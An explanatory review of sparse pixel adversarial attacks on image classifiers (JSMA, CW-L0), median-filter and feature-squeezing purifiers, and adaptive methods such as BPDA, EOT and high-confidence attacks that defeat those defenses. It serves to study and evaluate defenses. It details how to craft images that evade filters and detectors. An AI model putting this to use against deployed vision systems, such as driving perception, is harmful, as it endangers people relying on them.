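# Cleaning images to remove sparse pixel attacks, and how adaptive attacks defeat it

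## Sparse pixel attacks, purifiers and adaptive attackers

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an image a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an image altered to make the classifier return the wrong label, although a person still sees the original object. Sparse attacks do this by changing only a few pixels, often by a large amount, so the altered image looks like a photograph with specks on it. Engineers have been removing specks from photographs for decades, and many proposed defenses therefore clean the image with a step called a purifier before classifying it. How well a purifier scores depends heavily on whether the attacker knew about it.

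Most experiments on the subject use one of three public image datasets. MNIST contains 28 × 28 pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 pixel color images in ten classes, and ImageNet contains much larger photographs in a thousand classes.

### Counting changed pixels

Let $x$ be the original image and $x'$ the altered one, with every intensity on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The L0 distance between them is the number of positions at which they differ:

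$$\|x'-x\|_0 = \#\{\,i : x'_i \neq x_i\,\}$$

L0 distance counts the pixels that change, regardless of how much each one changes. A pixel that goes from 0.50 to 0.51 adds one to the count, and so does a pixel that goes from black to white. A sparse perturbation (L0 perturbation) changes at most $k$ pixels, where $k$ is the pixel budget. A dense perturbation may change every pixel, but it has a limit on either the largest single change (L-infinity distance) or the Euclidean length of the whole change (L2 distance). On an MNIST image, adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels gives an L0 distance of 784, an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. Turning five pixels from black to white gives distances of 5, 1 and about 2.2, respectively. A purifier that removes one of these changes may leave the other intact, so a good score against dense perturbations is weak evidence that a purifier works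 against sparse ones.

In a color image each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the number of changed positions depends on whether a "position" means a pixel or a single channel. Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, give the example of a pixel that an attack moved from [0.32, 0.56, 0.62] to [0.33, 0.55, 0.96], which is one changed pixel but three changed channel values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three values differs, and doubt that counting channels describes a meaningful attacker. Other work does count channels. An attacker limited to 30 channel values can recolor ten pixels completely or change one channel in each of thirty pixels, while an attacker limited to 30 pixels can change up to 90 channel values. *Sparse-RS*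 (2020), which describes a sparse attack based on random search, treats the two budgets as separate threat models that should not be compared directly.

### How JSMA and CW-L0 choose pixels

Finding the smallest set of pixels that changes the label is hard. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to pick ten of them. The exact problem is NP-hard, as Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard note in *SparseFool*. The L0 count also gives an optimizer no gradient to follow, because it jumps by one when a pixel changes by any amount. Practical attacks therefore approximate the solution. Two early ones, JSMA and CW-L0, appear in many evaluations of purifiers.

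Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, or JSMA. The attacker picks a target class $t$ and works greedily. At each step the attack computes how every class score $Z_j$ would respond to a small increase in every pixel. For each pair of pixels $(p,q)$ it then adds up two quantities:

$$\alpha = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\sum_{j\neq t} \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

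Here $\alpha$ is the pair's effect on the target class and $\beta$ is its total effect on all the other classes. Among pairs with $\alpha>0$ and $\beta<0$, the attack picks the one with the largest product $-\alpha\beta$, sets both pixels to full brightness, removes them from the candidates and recomputes the derivatives. It stops when the classifier outputs $t$ or the budget runs out, and it never undoes a choice.

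The attack searches for pairs of pixels because single pixels rarely meet both conditions. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 but pushes the other classes up by 0.1, while another has a target derivative of −0.5 and pushes the other classes down by 6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they give $\alpha = 4.5$ and $\beta = -5.9$, so the pair does. On MNIST the attack reached its target in 97.1% of attempts, and successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. Searching over pairs takes a great deal of computation on large images. Carlini and Wagner estimated about $2^{36}$ operations per step on ImageNet and could not run the attack there.

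Carlini and Wagner's CW-L0 attack starts with every pixel open to change and gradually removes pixels from that set, whereas JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds some.

1. Run an L2 attack that may alter only the allowed pixels. It looks for a change $\delta$ that makes $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(x+\delta)$ small, where $\ell$ measures how far the target class still trails the leading class. The constant $c$ starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds.
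2. At the resulting adversarial image, compute the gradient $g$ of $\ell$. For each pixel, the size of $g_i\cdot\delta_i$ estimates how much that pixel's change contributed to the misclassification.
3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value, for good.
4. Repeat from the previous solution until the L2 attack fails. The last success is the answer.

Using the product in step 2 can rank pixels differently from using the size of the move alone. If one pixel has moved by 0.8 where the gradient has size 0.1, and another by 0.3 where the gradient has size 2, their contributions are 0.08 and 0.6, so the attack freezes the first pixel even though it moved further. When Carlini and Wagner ranked pixels by the size of the move alone, the final number of changed pixels was 1.5 times as high. The procedure stops when it can't shrink the set of changed pixels further, though a quite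 different set might be smaller. On MNIST with randomly chosen targets, CW-L0 needed to change 16 pixels on average and JSMA 56.

### Why the changed pixels end up extreme

An L0 budget limits only the number of pixels changed, so an attacker gets the most from each pixel by moving it as far as it can go. In a linear approximation near the boundary between two classes, moving pixel $i$ by $r_i$ shifts the difference between their scores by roughly $w_i r_i$, where $w_i$ is that pixel's weight. Suppose the attacker needs a shift of 1.2, the three most influential pixels have weights 2, 1.5 and 1, and each has a value of 0.5 in a valid range of 0 to 1. Moving the first pixel by 0.5 gives a shift of 1.0, and moving the second by about 0.13 supplies the rest, so two pixels are enough. If each change were limited to 0.1, all three pixels together would give a shift of only 0.45. The linear step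 in SparseFool works the same way. It moves the coordinate with the largest weight as far as needed, or to the edge of the valid range, before turning to the next.

Sparse solutions tend to overshoot the range of pixel values an image file can hold. Modas and colleagues ran a simpler sparse attack that ignored this range, and it fooled an ImageNet classifier almost every time while altering 0.037% of the pixels. After they clipped the values back into the range, the success rate was 13%.

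Sparse attacks produce extreme pixel values in different ways. JSMA sets each chosen pixel to full brightness, and Papernot and colleagues report that smaller steps made the attack alter more pixels. Sparse-RS starts each changed pixel with every color channel at either 0 or 1. CW-L0 doesn't set extreme values directly, and its inner L2 attack even penalizes large changes, but as the set of pixels it may alter shrinks, the remaining ones must change more to fool the classifier. Zuo and colleagues also report that the altered pixels tend to be scattered in small, isolated spots.

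This makes sparse attacks resemble salt-and-pepper noise, the speckle that appears when a random share of an image's pixels turns fully black or fully white, as a faulty sensor or a bad transmission can cause. Modas and colleagues used something very close to it as a baseline for their attack, setting randomly chosen channel values to 0 or 255. The resemblance is only visual, because an attacker chooses the most damaging positions instead of random ones. A sparse attack also doesn't have to look like noise. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) limits each pixel's change according to how much the colors vary around it, and newer attacks have other ways of avoiding conspicuous values. Attacks that minimize the number of changed pixels tend to produce extreme values, and a purifier that looks for extreme pixels depends on that tendency.

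### Purifiers and detectors

The defended system uses a purifier $p$ to clean an image $x$, then a classifier $f$ to label the result, so its output is $f(p(x))$. The purifier has two conflicting goals. It should change an ordinary image little, $p(x)\approx x$, or the classifier will start to mislabel it, but it should change the altered pixels in an attacked image a great deal. Clean accuracy, the share of images that the system labels correctly without an attack, measures how well it meets the first goal. Robust accuracy is the same share under the strongest attack tried so far, so it can only fall as attacks improve.

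The budget limits how many pixels the attacker can change before cleaning. An attack within budget $k$ succeeds if $\|x'-x\|_0\le k$ and $f(p(x'))$ is wrong, regardless of how many pixels $p$ changes.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) distinguish defenses that try to label an adversarial image correctly from detectors, which try to recognize it and refuse to label it. A detector can wrongly flag unaltered images, and an attacker who faces one has to fool the classifier and evade detection at the same time. An attacker who faces a purifier only has to cause a wrong label. Some systems combine the two and clean only the images that a detector has flagged, so one paper can report both a detection rate and an accuracy after cleaning, which are not interchangeable.

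### What the attacker knows

A non-adaptive attack, also called static or oblivious, is computed on the classifier $f$ alone, ignoring the purifier $p$. An adaptive attack targets $f(p(x))$ as a whole, with knowledge of both parts. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe a similar scale for attacks on detectors. A zero-knowledge adversary is unaware of any defense, a limited-knowledge adversary knows the type of defense and how it was trained but does not have the trained model, and a perfect-knowledge adversary has every parameter. If a defense is randomized, even the best-informed attacker is usually assumed to know only the distribution of the random choices, not the actual draws.

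Papers use these terms differently. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a purifier, calls an attack "gray-box" when the adversary has the classifier but not the purification process. Under this report's definitions, that attack is non-adaptive.

Athalye and Carlini (2018) argue in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that stopping an attacker who is unaware of the defense is not enough, because any serious attacker will consider that a defense may be in place and try to get around it. Carlini and Wagner had introduced the unaware attacker as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defenses fail even then. Many published defenses already stop this attacker, so showing that another one does adds little. Even in a black-box setting, where the attacker cannot see inside the system, the standard assumption is that the attacker knows the defense exists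 and lacks only its exact parameters.

A non-adaptive score measures how well the purifier handles adversarial images computed for an unprotected classifier. A defense that fails this test will also fail against an attacker who knows about the purifier. Passing cannot support a claim of security, because an informed attacker may still defeat the defense.

Researchers now largely accept that defenses need adaptive testing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defenses, almost all with adaptive tests of their own, and reduced the accuracy of every one. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without fitting it to the new one. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot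 be automated, since each defense needs its own. When a results table labels an attack "adaptive", the reader therefore has to check how much effort went into fitting it to the defense.

### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks follow a gradient. They compute how the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, changes with each pixel, take a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat. JSMA and CW-L0 both depend on derivatives of this kind. Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes these derivatives useless. The attack stalls and the defense looks strong, but adversarial images still exist and another method could find them. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) explains that a gradient can be useless because it is too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. One of its examples is a staircase function, which is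 flat almost everywhere.

Purifiers are unusually prone to gradient masking, often without the designer intending it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that results from how a defense is built, and trace it to three causes. A step such as rounding or swapping pixels has no usable derivative, which they call a shattered gradient. Random cleaning gives a different gradient on every run. A purifier that loops through a network many times behaves like an extremely deep network, in which gradients can shrink to nothing or explode.

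Some symptoms reveal gradient masking. An attack without access to the gradient may beat one that uses it, random guessing may find adversarial images where a gradient attack finds none, or a bigger budget may not bring more successes. An attack may also fall short of 100% success with no limit on its changes, even though an attacker who may change all the pixels can simply submit a picture of something else. Plotting the loss around an image can also help detect masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows that the loss surface of a randomized defense has many spikes and local minima. With the random choices held fixed, the surface became much smoother, though one significant local minimum remained.

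### BPDA: a stand-in for a missing gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's answer to shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards, and on the way back, when computing the gradient, replaces it with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For a purifier with $p(x)\approx x$ the simplest stand-in is the identity, whose derivative is 1. The gradient at a point $\hat x$ then becomes

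$$\nabla_x f(p(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=p(\hat x)}$$

In words: clean the image, take the bare classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and apply it to the uncleaned one.

In a simple example, an image has one pixel and the purifier rounds it to the nearest tenth. The classifier's margin is $m(z) = 0.5 - z^2$. The label is right while $m$ is positive, so the attacker wants to push it below zero. The pixel starts at 0.42, which the purifier rounds to 0.4, giving a margin of 0.34. Any value between 0.35 and 0.45 also rounds to 0.4, so the true gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack never changes the pixel. BPDA instead uses the slope of $m$ at 0.4, which is −0.8, so the attacker brightens the pixel. With a step size of 0.1, the pixel goes to 0.50, 0.60, 0.72 and then 0.86. The last value rounds to 0.9, where the margin is −0.31 and the label is wrong.

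The example also shows why the real purifier has to stay in the forward pass. An attacker who ignored the rounding would stop at 0.71, where the classifier alone already gives the wrong label. The purifier would then round 0.71 to 0.7 and restore the right label by a margin of 0.01. Athalye and colleagues found in practice that using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes made the attack far weaker or useless.

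Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps; *PurSAMERE* runs it with 20 and with 200. The identity function is also a good stand-in for the purifier only where the purifier changes little. This is a real limitation for sparse attacks, because a purifier that works as intended overwrites the pixels the attacker altered. Gradients computed with the identity treat those pixels as if they still affected the classifier's output, even though the purifier has removed their influence. A BPDA attack that uses the identity may therefore fail because the defense is strong or because the identity is a bad stand-in.

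### EOT: averaging over random draws

Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised it for physical objects, which a camera may see from any angle and in any light. They optimized the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle over many simulated views at once, and a classifier then labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The same idea applies to a purifier $p_r$ that makes random choices $r$. The attacker aims at the average outcome and estimates its gradient from $n$ independent draws, with fresh draws at each step:

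$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f(p_r(x))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f\big(p_{r_i}(x)\big)$$

Suppose an image has four pixels and the purifier blacks out one of them at random. The margin is $m = 1 + z_1(1-3z_2)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the first two pixels after masking. Before masking, the first pixel, $x_1$, starts at 0.2 and the second is at full brightness. The attacker may change only $x_1$.

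| Pixel blacked out | Slope of the margin in $x_1$ | Margin at $x_1=0.2$ | Margin at $x_1=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.6 | −1.0 |

An attacker who happens to draw the mask on pixel 2 sees a slope of +1 and wrongly darkens the first pixel. The average slope over the four masks is −0.75, so an attacker who follows it brightens the pixel instead. At full brightness, the classifier errs under two of the four masks. Success against a random purifier is therefore a rate, and an evaluation has to classify each attacked image several times to estimate it.

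Attackers often need both techniques at once. PurSAMERE describes combining them by running several independent purifications for each BPDA step, so 200 steps with 20 draws each would require 4,000 purifications per image. If a purifier is differentiable, recent evaluations tend to use its exact gradient, even when the purifier has many steps and takes a lot of compute. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) shows how to compute this gradient with limited memory. The attack in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) also differentiates through every denoising step and averages the loss over noise draws, using BPDA only for JPEG compression.

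Neither technique is limited to dense perturbations. Both produce a gradient that, as Tramèr and colleagues note, an attacker can use in any standard attack. CW-L0 uses gradients both to find an adversarial image and to decide which pixel to freeze. An adaptive version has to take both gradients from $f(p(x))$. Otherwise it will keep the pixels that matter for the classifier alone, which may be the ones the purifier erases.

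## Median filtering

The usual remedy for salt-and-pepper noise is the median filter, so it was an obvious purifier to try against sparse attacks. The filter slides a small square window across the image, sorts the pixel values inside it and gives the pixel at the center the middle value. In a 3 × 3 window that is the fifth of nine:

$$p(x)_i = \operatorname{median}\{x_j : j\in W_i\}$$

where $W_i$ is the window centered on pixel $i$. Suppose eight pixels in a window have the value 0.2 and the one at the center is a white speck with the value 1. Averaging the nine would give 0.29 and leave a faint smudge. The median is 0.2, so the speck disappears completely.

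### What survives a 3 × 3 window

If an attacker turns pixels white in a dark region where every pixel was originally 0, a pixel there is white after median filtering only if at least five of the nine values in its window are white.

In a flat region the attacker has to supply all five. A lone white pixel adds one white value to each window that contains it, and a 2 × 2 block adds at most four, so the filter erases both. In a block of two rows by three columns, the windows centered on the two middle pixels contain all six white pixels, so the middle pixels stay white. The windows centered on the corners contain only four, so the corners turn dark. Larger solid rectangles also lose only their four corners. A straight line one pixel wide vanishes however long it is, because no window contains more than three of its pixels.

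An attacker can get past the filter by changing far fewer pixels at an edge. Suppose the image is dark to the left of a straight vertical edge and white to the right. A dark pixel touching the edge already has three white neighbors, in the column to its right. If the attacker whitens only that pixel, four of the nine values in its window are white, so the filter restores it. If the attacker also whitens the pixel directly above or below, each changed pixel has five white values in its window, so both survive. Where the edge shifts sideways by one pixel, one dark pixel has a fourth white neighbor directly above or below it, and whitening that pixel alone is enough.

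| Place | Pixels changed | Most white values in the window of a dark pixel | Changed pixels after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat region, lone pixel | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat region, 2 × 2 block | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Flat region, plus sign | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Flat region, 2 × 3 block | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Flat region, 4 × 5 block | 20 | 9 | 16 |
| Straight edge, lone pixel | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Straight edge, vertical pair | 2 | 5 | 2 |
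| One-pixel step in an edge | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If an attacker scatters 20 isolated pixels over a flat background, the filter removes all of them. If the attacker packs the same 20 pixels into one block, 16 changed pixels remain after filtering, and if they are placed as ten pairs along straight edges, all 20 survive. On a flat background, getting one isolated pixel through takes five changed pixels, four of which only keep the fifth from being filtered out, but at an edge the image's own pixels provide that support.

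Photographs are rarely flat, and in textured areas a median filter limits the damage from each changed pixel but doesn't remove it. Suppose the values in a 3×3 window are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, with 0.5 at the center. Raising the center pixel to 1 moves the median to 0.6. An attacker who changes $m$ of the nine values can move the median by at most $m$ places in the original sorted order when $m$ is four or less, and can set it freely when $m$ is five or more. Each pixel also lies in nine windows, so one large change to the input can cause small changes in up to nine output pixels.

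A median filter changes unaltered pixels along with altered ones, so it deletes thin lines and rounds off sharp corners even in images that no one has attacked. For this reason, it is often used as a baseline for inpainting defenses, which replace only suspicious pixels.

### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) made the median filter a well-known defense. Its premise is that an image contains far more detail than a classifier needs and that attackers exploit the excess, so a "squeezer" removes some of it. One squeezer rounds each color value to fewer levels, down to pure black and white on MNIST. Another is the median filter, mostly with a 2 × 2 window.

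A 2 × 2 window has no central pixel and no single middle value, so Xu and colleagues assign the result to the lower right pixel and use the greater of the two middle values. The output is therefore the second largest of the four values, which biases the filter toward bright pixels. It removes two adjacent black pixels on a white background, but two adjacent white pixels on a black background survive as a pair, turned from horizontal to vertical or the reverse. This bias makes JSMA's changes to MNIST digits harder to remove, because the digits are white on black and JSMA only brightens pixels.

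For each attack, Xu and colleagues took 100 images that the classifier labeled correctly without the filter, then attacked the classifier without accounting for the filter. They used two targets, the next class in the list and the class with the lowest predicted probability. CW-L0 changed about 5% of the pixels in an MNIST image (roughly 40) and 2% in a CIFAR-10 image (roughly 20). The table gives accuracy after filtering. Where there are two figures, the first is for the next-class target. JSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet.

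| Dataset | Filter | CW-L0 | JSMA | Range over dense attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 0%, 0% | 27%, 40% | 0–54% | 99.43% |
| MNIST | 2 × 2 | 39%, 36% | 62%, 56% | 16–70% | 99.28% |
| MNIST | 3 × 3 | 67%, 59% | 82%, 79% | 14–59% | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0–15% | 94.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 | 88%, 85% | 84%, 76% | 38–87% | 89.29% |
| ImageNet | none | 0%, 0% | – | 0–11% | 69.70% |
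| ImageNet | 2 × 2 | 85%, 85% | – | 22–84% | 65.40% |
| ImageNet | 3 × 3 | 81%, 79% | – | 33–79% | 62.10% |

The columns for attacked images include only images that the classifier originally got right, so they are not directly comparable with the last column. This is why ImageNet accuracy can be higher under attack (85%) than without an attack (65%).

The median filter worked as designed against these non-adaptive sparse attacks, but the other squeezers did not. Rounding MNIST pixels to black or white raised accuracy on one dense attack from 0% to 100% but left accuracy on CW-L0 at 0%, because a pixel changed from black to white stays white after rounding. Non-local means, which averages similar patches from a wider area, reached only 11% accuracy on CW-L0 images from CIFAR-10. On ordinary images, the median filter reduced accuracy only slightly for MNIST but raised the error rate for CIFAR-10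 from 5.2% to 10.7%.

The attack's confidence also seems to have mattered, because an image that has been pushed just past the decision boundary is easy to push back. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, ran CW-L0 with its default settings on 1,000 images per dataset. With the next class as the target, the 2 × 2 filter restored the right label on 76% of the attacked MNIST images, compared with 39% in the larger study, where they had tuned the attacks to produce confident errors. They remark that squeezing works so well against the Carlini–Wagner attacks partly because those attacks succeed at changing as little as possible.

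Xu and colleagues did not recommend relying on a squeezer alone, because an attacker could exploit it. With black-and-white rounding, for instance, an attacker could submit a uniformly gray-looking image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51, and the rounding would turn it into any picture the attacker liked. They proposed a detector instead. It runs the classifier on the image before and after squeezing and adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities:

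$$\text{score}(x) = \|f(x)-f(p(x))\|_1$$

Here $f$ returns a probability for each class. The score is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 2 when the classifier is certain of a different class each time. With several squeezers, the detector uses the largest of their scores. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the unattacked images used for tuning exceeded it.

The MNIST detector combined black-and-white rounding with the 2 × 2 median filter. It flagged 91% and 94% of the successful CW-L0 images for the two targets, and all the successful JSMA images. The CIFAR-10 detector also used non-local means. It flagged at least 98% of the successful CW-L0 images and 84% to 89% of the successful JSMA images, but only 21% of the successful images from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step dense attack. The false alarm rate was 4.0% on MNIST and 4.9% on CIFAR-10.

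### Optimizing through the filter

All these results came from attackers who ignored the filter. He and colleagues put it inside the optimization. They started from the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner and replaced the bare classifier with the filter and classifier together:

$$\min_{x'}\; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot J\big(f(p(x')),\,y\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $J$ penalizes the filtered image for still receiving it. The attack now searches for changes that matter after filtering. It succeeded on every image, with every filter size they tried.

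| Dataset | Filter | Success | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 100% | 1.38 |
| MNIST | 2 × 2 | 100% | 1.57 |
| MNIST | 3 × 3 | 100% | 1.29 |
| MNIST | 5 × 5 | 100% | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 100% | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 | 100% | 0.205 |

Only the 2 × 2 filter on MNIST increased the distortion an attacker needed, and the increase was slight. The 5 × 5 filter cut the required distortion by more than half, perhaps because it damages the digits so much that the classifier is already close to misclassifying them.

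He and colleagues measured distortion by L2 distance, which doesn't determine how many pixels changed. An L2 distance of 1.29 on MNIST could mean changing all 784 pixels by 0.046 each, or two pixels by 0.91 each. Xu and colleagues found that the ordinary L2 attack altered about 44% of the pixels in an MNIST image, so the adaptive version probably altered many as well. The experiment by He and colleagues shows that the median filter provides no general robustness, but finding out how many pixels an attacker needs would require an adaptive attack with a pixel budget.

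### Why the gradient gets through

A median filter does not cause gradient masking, even though sorting is not a smooth operation, because its output is always a copy of one of the input pixels. The derivative is 1 with respect to that pixel and 0 with respect to the other eight. In the window with values from 0.1 to 0.9, raising the pixel at 0.5 by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01. Once that pixel passes 0.6, the pixel at 0.6 becomes the median and has the derivative of 1 instead.

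Every output pixel of a median filter has a usable gradient, so an attacker can differentiate through the filter itself without BPDA. Rounding colors does block the gradient. To attack that defense, He and colleagues optimized without the rounding step, restarted from many random points, and kept any image that was still misclassified after rounding.

The median filter's gradient is exact, but it can mislead a sparse attack because each output pixel has a nonzero derivative only for the input pixel that supplies the median. Suppose five white pixels in a flat region keep one output pixel white, four of them at 1.0 and the fifth at 0.9. The median is 0.9, so only the fifth pixel has a nonzero derivative. The other four appear useless, although removing any of them would turn the output dark. CW-L0 freezes the pixel with the smallest product of gradient and change, so it would discard one of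 those four first. A sparse attack that simply differentiates through the filter may therefore fail even when a suitable group of pixels exists.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes the same effect in batch normalization, a step that rescales a network's internal values using statistics of the current batch of images. The MedBN defense replaces the mean in this step with a median. The median's derivative is zero for every sample except the median one, so direct optimization of an attack stalls. Attacks computed with ordinary batch normalization still succeeded about 80% of the time when transferred to the defended model.

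### The combined detector

To defeat the feature-squeezing detector, an attacker must make the classifier mislabel an image while keeping its prediction nearly the same on the squeezed copies. He et al. ran two copies of the classifier in parallel, one on the image and one on its median-filtered version, and followed the gradients from both. They left color rounding out of the gradient but included it when computing the detector's score, and kept only images that scored below 0.3076, a threshold from an early version of the defense.

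The attack again succeeded on every image. On MNIST the mean L2 distortion was 4.76, which is 23% more than the 3.86 needed against color rounding alone. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.601, and the attacked images had an average detector score of 0.168, lower and therefore more normal than the 0.225 of the unaltered originals.

Attacking color rounding alone had required a distortion of 0.945 on CIFAR-10, more than attacking the full detector. Color rounding can't really be the stronger defense, because an image that passes the full detector with such a low score will nearly always fool the color-rounded branch too. The attack on color rounding had missed better solutions. The distortion an attack finds is an upper limit on what an attacker needs, so a high value may only mean that the search was poor.

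Xu and colleagues replied in the published version of *Feature Squeezing*. They ran the same attack code on their own MNIST classifier with their current threshold of 0.0029, about a hundred times stricter. The success rate fell from 100% to 68% for untargeted attacks, 44% for the next-class target and 24% for the least likely class. The attack took about 20 seconds per image, about 60 times longer than the ordinary L2 attack.

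They also objected that the attack could change each pixel by any amount and often produced images that looked obviously wrong. When they limited each pixel's change to 0.3, its success rate fell to 1% for untargeted attacks and 0% for both targets. That limit is reasonable for dense perturbations, but it rules out the large changes that an L0 budget allows.

Xu and colleagues then randomized the detector by drawing the cutoff for black-and-white rounding from a normal distribution. This reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68% to 17%. Optimizing the attack against three cutoffs at once, a small-scale version of the idea behind EOT, raised it to 46.5%. They suggested randomizing the median filter's window as well, but did not test it.

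### Pushing further past the boundary

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that an attacker may not need the filter's gradient at all. They attacked the bare classifier but demanded a more confident error. The Carlini–Wagner loss has a setting $\kappa$ for this purpose:

$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{j\neq t} Z_j(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

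With $\kappa=0$, the attack can stop once the target class $t$ takes the lead, but with $\kappa=20$ it continues until $t$ leads every other class by 20.

A simplified case with two classes shows why this helps. Suppose the target class starts 5 points behind the correct one and the filter undoes half of any shift the attacker achieves. An attack that shifts the scores by just over 5 points fools the classifier on the unfiltered image, but only about 2.5 points of that shift remain after filtering, so the classifier gives the correct label again. The two predictions differ sharply, and the detector flags the image. To stay below the MNIST threshold of 0.0029, the target needs a lead of about 6.5 points after filtering. That requires a remaining shift of 11.5, so the original shift must be 23, which puts the target 18 points ahead before filtering. With the looser threshold of 0.3076, a lead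 of about 8.4 points before filtering would be enough.

Sharma and Chen tested the idea on 100 images from each dataset, using the detectors and thresholds of Xu and colleagues. On MNIST, the untargeted Carlini–Wagner L2 attack never got past the detector at $\kappa=10$, the setting used in the original evaluation, but it succeeded on 64% of images at $\kappa=30$ and 87% at $\kappa=40$. On CIFAR-10, its success rate rose from 32% at $\kappa=10$ to 100% at $\kappa=70$. The stronger attacks distorted the images more. On CIFAR-10, the mean L2 distance rose from 0.27 to 2.83, although Sharma and Chen judged the changes still visually minor.

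Sharma and Chen had better results with EAD, an attack that also penalizes the L1 distance, the sum of all absolute changes. At $\kappa=30$ on MNIST, it got past the detector on 95% of images with a total change of 20.2, against 34.3 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. An L1 penalty tends to set many small changes to exactly zero, so EAD is closer to a sparse attack than anything else in these tests. They don't report pixel counts, but EAD must have altered at least 20 pixels on average, and possibly far more, because no pixel can change by more than 1.

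This attack used no knowledge of the filter except that a stronger attack setting evaded it. That result weakens the claim that feature squeezing at least stops attackers who are unaware of it, because the original detection rates depended on attacks that stopped early.

### Later median-based defenses

Median filtering also did well in the adversarial attack and defense competition at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. Yerkebulan Berdibekov's entry took fourth place in the defense track by putting a 2 × 2 median filter in front of several adversarially trained models, which had been trained on both attacked and ordinary images. The attacks were dense and could change every pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255. In Berdibekov's tests, a strong attack computed on the same models without the filter fooled the four-model ensemble on all the images, but adding the filter reduced this to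 39%.

The filter made little difference for ordinarily trained models. One such model, which was not used to compute the attack, misclassified 81% of the attacked images without the filter and 76% with it. Berdibekov concluded that the filter probably did not clean the images. It may instead have disrupted perturbations that fitted the adversarially trained models very closely. During the competition, other teams developed smoothed perturbations that fooled smoothing defenses 50% to 60% of the time.

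The median filter is still a common defense. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes it among the standard defenses for a car's vision system, and *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists preprocessing as the first of three stages of defense against one-pixel attacks. Recent tests, though, have mostly used dense or patch attacks computed without the filter. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) evaluates 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 medians against non-adaptive FGSM, which the filter already had trouble stopping in 2017.

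*VisualJevBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that return structured decisions about images, compares six defenses on attacks that had already succeeded against the unprotected models. Median filtering stopped the largest share of these attacks, but no preprocessing method stopped more than 28% on average. Median filtering also made 13.89% of initially correct decisions wrong in the task where the model must return a box.

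Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, returned to comparing predictions before and after filtering. They applied a 3 × 3 median filter to images and measured how much a deepfake detector's output changed. For the best of six detectors, this change separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the source of the images. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image shows a larger change than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

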